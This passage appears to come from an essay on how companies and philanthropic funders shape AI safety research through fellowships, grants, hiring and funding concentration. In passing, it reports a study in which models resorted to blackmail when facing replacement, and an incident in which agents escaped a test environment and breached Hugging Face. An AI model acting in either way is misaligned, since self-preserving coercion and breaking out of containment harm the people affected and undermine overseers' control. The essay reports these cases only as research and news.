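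The pledge makes a company job less attractive without ruling it out. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A former student who earned that salary and donated half would still have two and a half times the stipend, before tax. Someone who waits two years does not have to donate. The wording does not specify whether a person who joins after 18 months has to donate for six months or for as long as the job lasts.

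The pledge applies only to jobs, so it does not stop a fellow from using a company's models, taking free credits or writing papers with its staff. It also favours one side of a disagreement among researchers. Some think they can do the most good on a company's safety team, and a fellow who comes to agree faces a heavy penalty for joining one. The institute also limits fellows' research questions to existential safety.

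### Fellowships and grants from AI companies

Anthropic has much more say over the research in its four-month fellowship. Fellows work on empirical questions that match the company's research priorities. Anthropic researchers pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 in total, six times a Buterin fellow's whole research fund.

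More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Some results are unflattering to the industry. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. The publication rate is still weak evidence of freedom to publish. Unpublished projects may have failed or still be in progress, and because Anthropic's staff suggest the ideas, few fellows are likely to start work the company would not want published.

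Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic, so the programme is also a recruitment route. Fellows who want a job at the company have a reason to please their mentors.

OpenAI (2026) describes its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, as support for independent research. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors, and the company expects them to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output by the end. It particularly wants empirical work. Fellows receive a stipend, compute and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, though the timing alone does not show why OpenAI created it.

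One of the dissolved teams, Superalignment, had earlier run a grant programme with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic labs, nonprofits and individuals $100,000 to $2 million each from a $10 million fund. Graduate students could win a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for compute and research. OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It asked grantees for a brief email each quarter and expected them to make their results public.

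OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme favoured topics from the company's agenda, such as whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model. OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, and a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* reported that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy. If so, OpenAI influenced how academics spent $10 million while contributing no more than $5 million. OpenAI also hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year, but a student partway through a doctorate could not safely rely on funding from a company team that might close.

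Companies can also pay into a fund that someone else runs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. At first the Meridian Institute administered it independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the forum, which the same four companies founded, took over. The Alignment Project, by contrast, had a government institute between its company backers and its grantees.

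The AI Safety Fund pays only for research on leading AI models that companies have already deployed. This excludes experiments on unreleased models and most theory. Of the 11 grants in its second round, four went to universities and at least four concern biological or cyber threats. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects. But the fund has supported work that could produce uncomfortable results for its backers, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test examines whether leading models could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

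| Award | Choice of question | Publication | Later jobs and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin fellowship | The fellow's, within existential safety | No company involvement | Heavy cost for joining certain companies |
| Anthropic fellowship | Chosen from mentors' ideas | Public output is the aim | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Within OpenAI's priority areas, with a mentor | Substantial output expected | Ends after about five months |
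| Superalignment student fellowship | The student's, with preferred topics | Results had to be public | One year, with a hope of more |
| AI Safety Fund | Must concern a deployed leading model | Fund planned to publish results | Little money left |

Even when researchers are required to publish their work, a company or funder may be able to ask for changes first. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Researchers then avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. Outside grantees may have more protection than employees, but the account shows how limits on publishing can also affect which questions researchers choose to study.

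### Company influence on research topics

Company researchers and academics often work together. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Only about a tenth of the papers with company authors came entirely from companies. They count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but did not test whether these affiliations changed what researchers studied or found.

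Direct company funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding. Papers with public or nonprofit funding leaned more towards theory, while company-funded papers concentrated on subjects that need large amounts of data and computing.

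This pattern fits the concern that company money draws academics towards experiments, but companies may fund academics who already do them. The differences are also small. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded work more than average, but by the same measure the other two groups were even more insular. The data end in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS.

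*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, using an AI model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities did more work on ethics and bias.

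Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms of AI products, such as misinformation or medical applications. Misinformation appeared in 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, but a category that included persuasion, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective) accounted for about 0.4% of papers in each group. The subjects in that category are the closest on the list to alignment, so the study provides little evidence that companies neglect them more than universities do.

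Strauss and colleagues compared employers, so their results do not show how a company grant affects a professor who takes one. They attribute the neglect of deployed products partly to commercial incentives and partly to a focus on existential risk, which they believe spread to universities through centres such as CHAI. If they are right, philanthropic money, like company money, could push academics away from studying deployed products.

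Social media research is a closer parallel. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found ties to industry in 49% of published work. These ties were common in studies of why people share misinformation and rare in studies of how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, though the study could not show that their money caused it. The equivalent in alignment would be plenty of research on how criminals misuse models and little on how companies' decisions make the models unsafe.

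The prospect of a company job may matter more than a grant, because it also affects people who have never taken company money. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into industry. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers who used deep learning were much more likely than others to move to industry. Fellows who do experiments may therefore think about company jobs more than theorists do.

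Moving to a company does not always change a researcher's work. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many researchers who had moved said they were still doing much the same kind of work. Those interviews took place before AI companies had major commercial products to protect. A better test would follow researchers before and after they take company money, and compare them with similar researchers who never do.

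Undisclosed ties would make such a study difficult. Scientists generally know that they should declare payments and shares, but they vary in whether they declare past funding, special access to data and collaborations, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors did not disclose their company affiliations. Free model credits are even easier to overlook, and many alignment fellows depend on them.

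### Dependence on a few philanthropic funders

Philanthropic money can free researchers from depending on companies, but most of it comes from one funder. In the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving accounts for almost three-quarters of the listed funders' spending on AI safety in 2025 and about 56% of what they expect to spend in 2026. These shares are rough because some money that one funder gives to another is counted twice.

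Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. One programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A funder can therefore influence which questions researchers choose without attaching conditions to a grant. Lewars acknowledges that he could benefit if donors spread their money more widely, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and a small fund.

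Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admitted that it had been slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, said it was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting such work, and welcomed other funders who could correct its blind spots. Researchers whose approach does not appeal to the largest funder have fewer places to seek funding. This has reportedly been a problem for agent foundations, the branch of theory that the first Buterin postdoc studied.

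Social ties can also narrow the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread ideas through the AI safety community. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they noted the community's reliance on trust and reputation and were concerned that a close-knit group could develop a monoculture. A monoculture would affect fellowships and lab-scale grants alike, since the same people may referee both.

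Mechanistic interpretability is a disputed example of companies and funders influencing research. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But researchers can also take up a subject because it looks promising. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in this area.

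Other critics focus on what the field leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers do not treat racism and discrimination as catastrophic. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objects that funders favour technical alignment over research with human participants. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands, which few fellows could afford.

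The main reply to these critics is that the field would have been much smaller without its few funders. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that few philanthropists were involved when Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. They say Open Philanthropy gave grantees a lot of flexibility and deliberately supported people who disagreed with it and with one another. It also awarded the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking about AI risk. But their examples mostly concern the size of the risks, and a funder could welcome that debate while still favouring a few technical approaches.

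The critics and the funders could both be right. Suppose 20 researchers are spread evenly over four topics, and a new funder pays for 60 more on one topic and five more on each of the others. The favoured topic's share of researchers rises from 25% to 68%, so the field is narrower, but every topic has at least twice as many researchers as before. The funder would do harm if people left the other topics to win its grants, or if other donors stayed away because they thought the field no longer needed their money.

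More funders would help only if they made different choices. Lewars concedes that new foundations might hire people with the same views, and that having more funders raises the chance that one will back a harmful project. He still thinks a handful of large funders would be better than one. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than its main one more than doubled in 2025. This makes its income more secure, but researchers still have to persuade the same staff.

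Some of the new money will also come from AI companies' owners. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the third-largest funder in the bulletin's estimates for 2026, at $250 million. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving, based on the wealth of the foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees. Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies might still fund tough criticism of them, but a sharp fall in the companies' shares could reduce the money for independent research, perhaps just when the companies were cutting their own safety teams.

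### The bargaining power of fellows and institutes

A fellow with five years of guaranteed money can ignore the funder's preferences for most of that time. This independence weakens towards the end, when the fellow needs a job and may hesitate to publish something a likely employer would dislike. It is strongest for a theorist who plans to stay at a university, and weakest for an experimenter who relies on a company's free credits and hopes to work for that company.

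A funder could reduce the pressure to take a company job by paying for an extra year after the fellowship. The stipend would cost $80,000 at the Buterin postdoctoral rate. The fellow could turn down a company job while waiting for a university post, without having to promise never to take one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute similarly gave two years of support to investigators it dropped.

Companies sometimes give institutes access that they do not give individuals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. The Next Web reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's own safety fellows cannot use its internal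 systems. Redwood is not a university lab, and an investigation after an accident is unusual, but a company is more likely to give access to an established group whose findings outsiders will trust.

An institute can also negotiate publication rights before it starts work, and turn the project down if the terms are bad. A single fellow usually has to accept a company's standard terms or use a different model. But the institute's bargaining power depends on having other work and funding. If its main project requires one company's unreleased model, that company can end the project by withdrawing access, however large the institute's grant.

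Philanthropic funders have similar power because they decide whether to renew grants. CHAI, for example, relied so heavily on Open Philanthropy that a serious falling-out would have put much of its funding at risk. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source. This can limit their budgets. An institute that accepts at most half its budget from one funder, and can raise only $600,000 a year elsewhere, can't spend more than $1.2 million a year even if the funder would give more.

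Junior staff may benefit little from an institute's independence, since the director often chooses their topics and they may want company jobs when their contracts end. An institute with money for permanent posts can offer them an alternative to company jobs, which a fellowship cannot do. Without that money, its staff will face the same choice as fellows, but with less control over their research until then.
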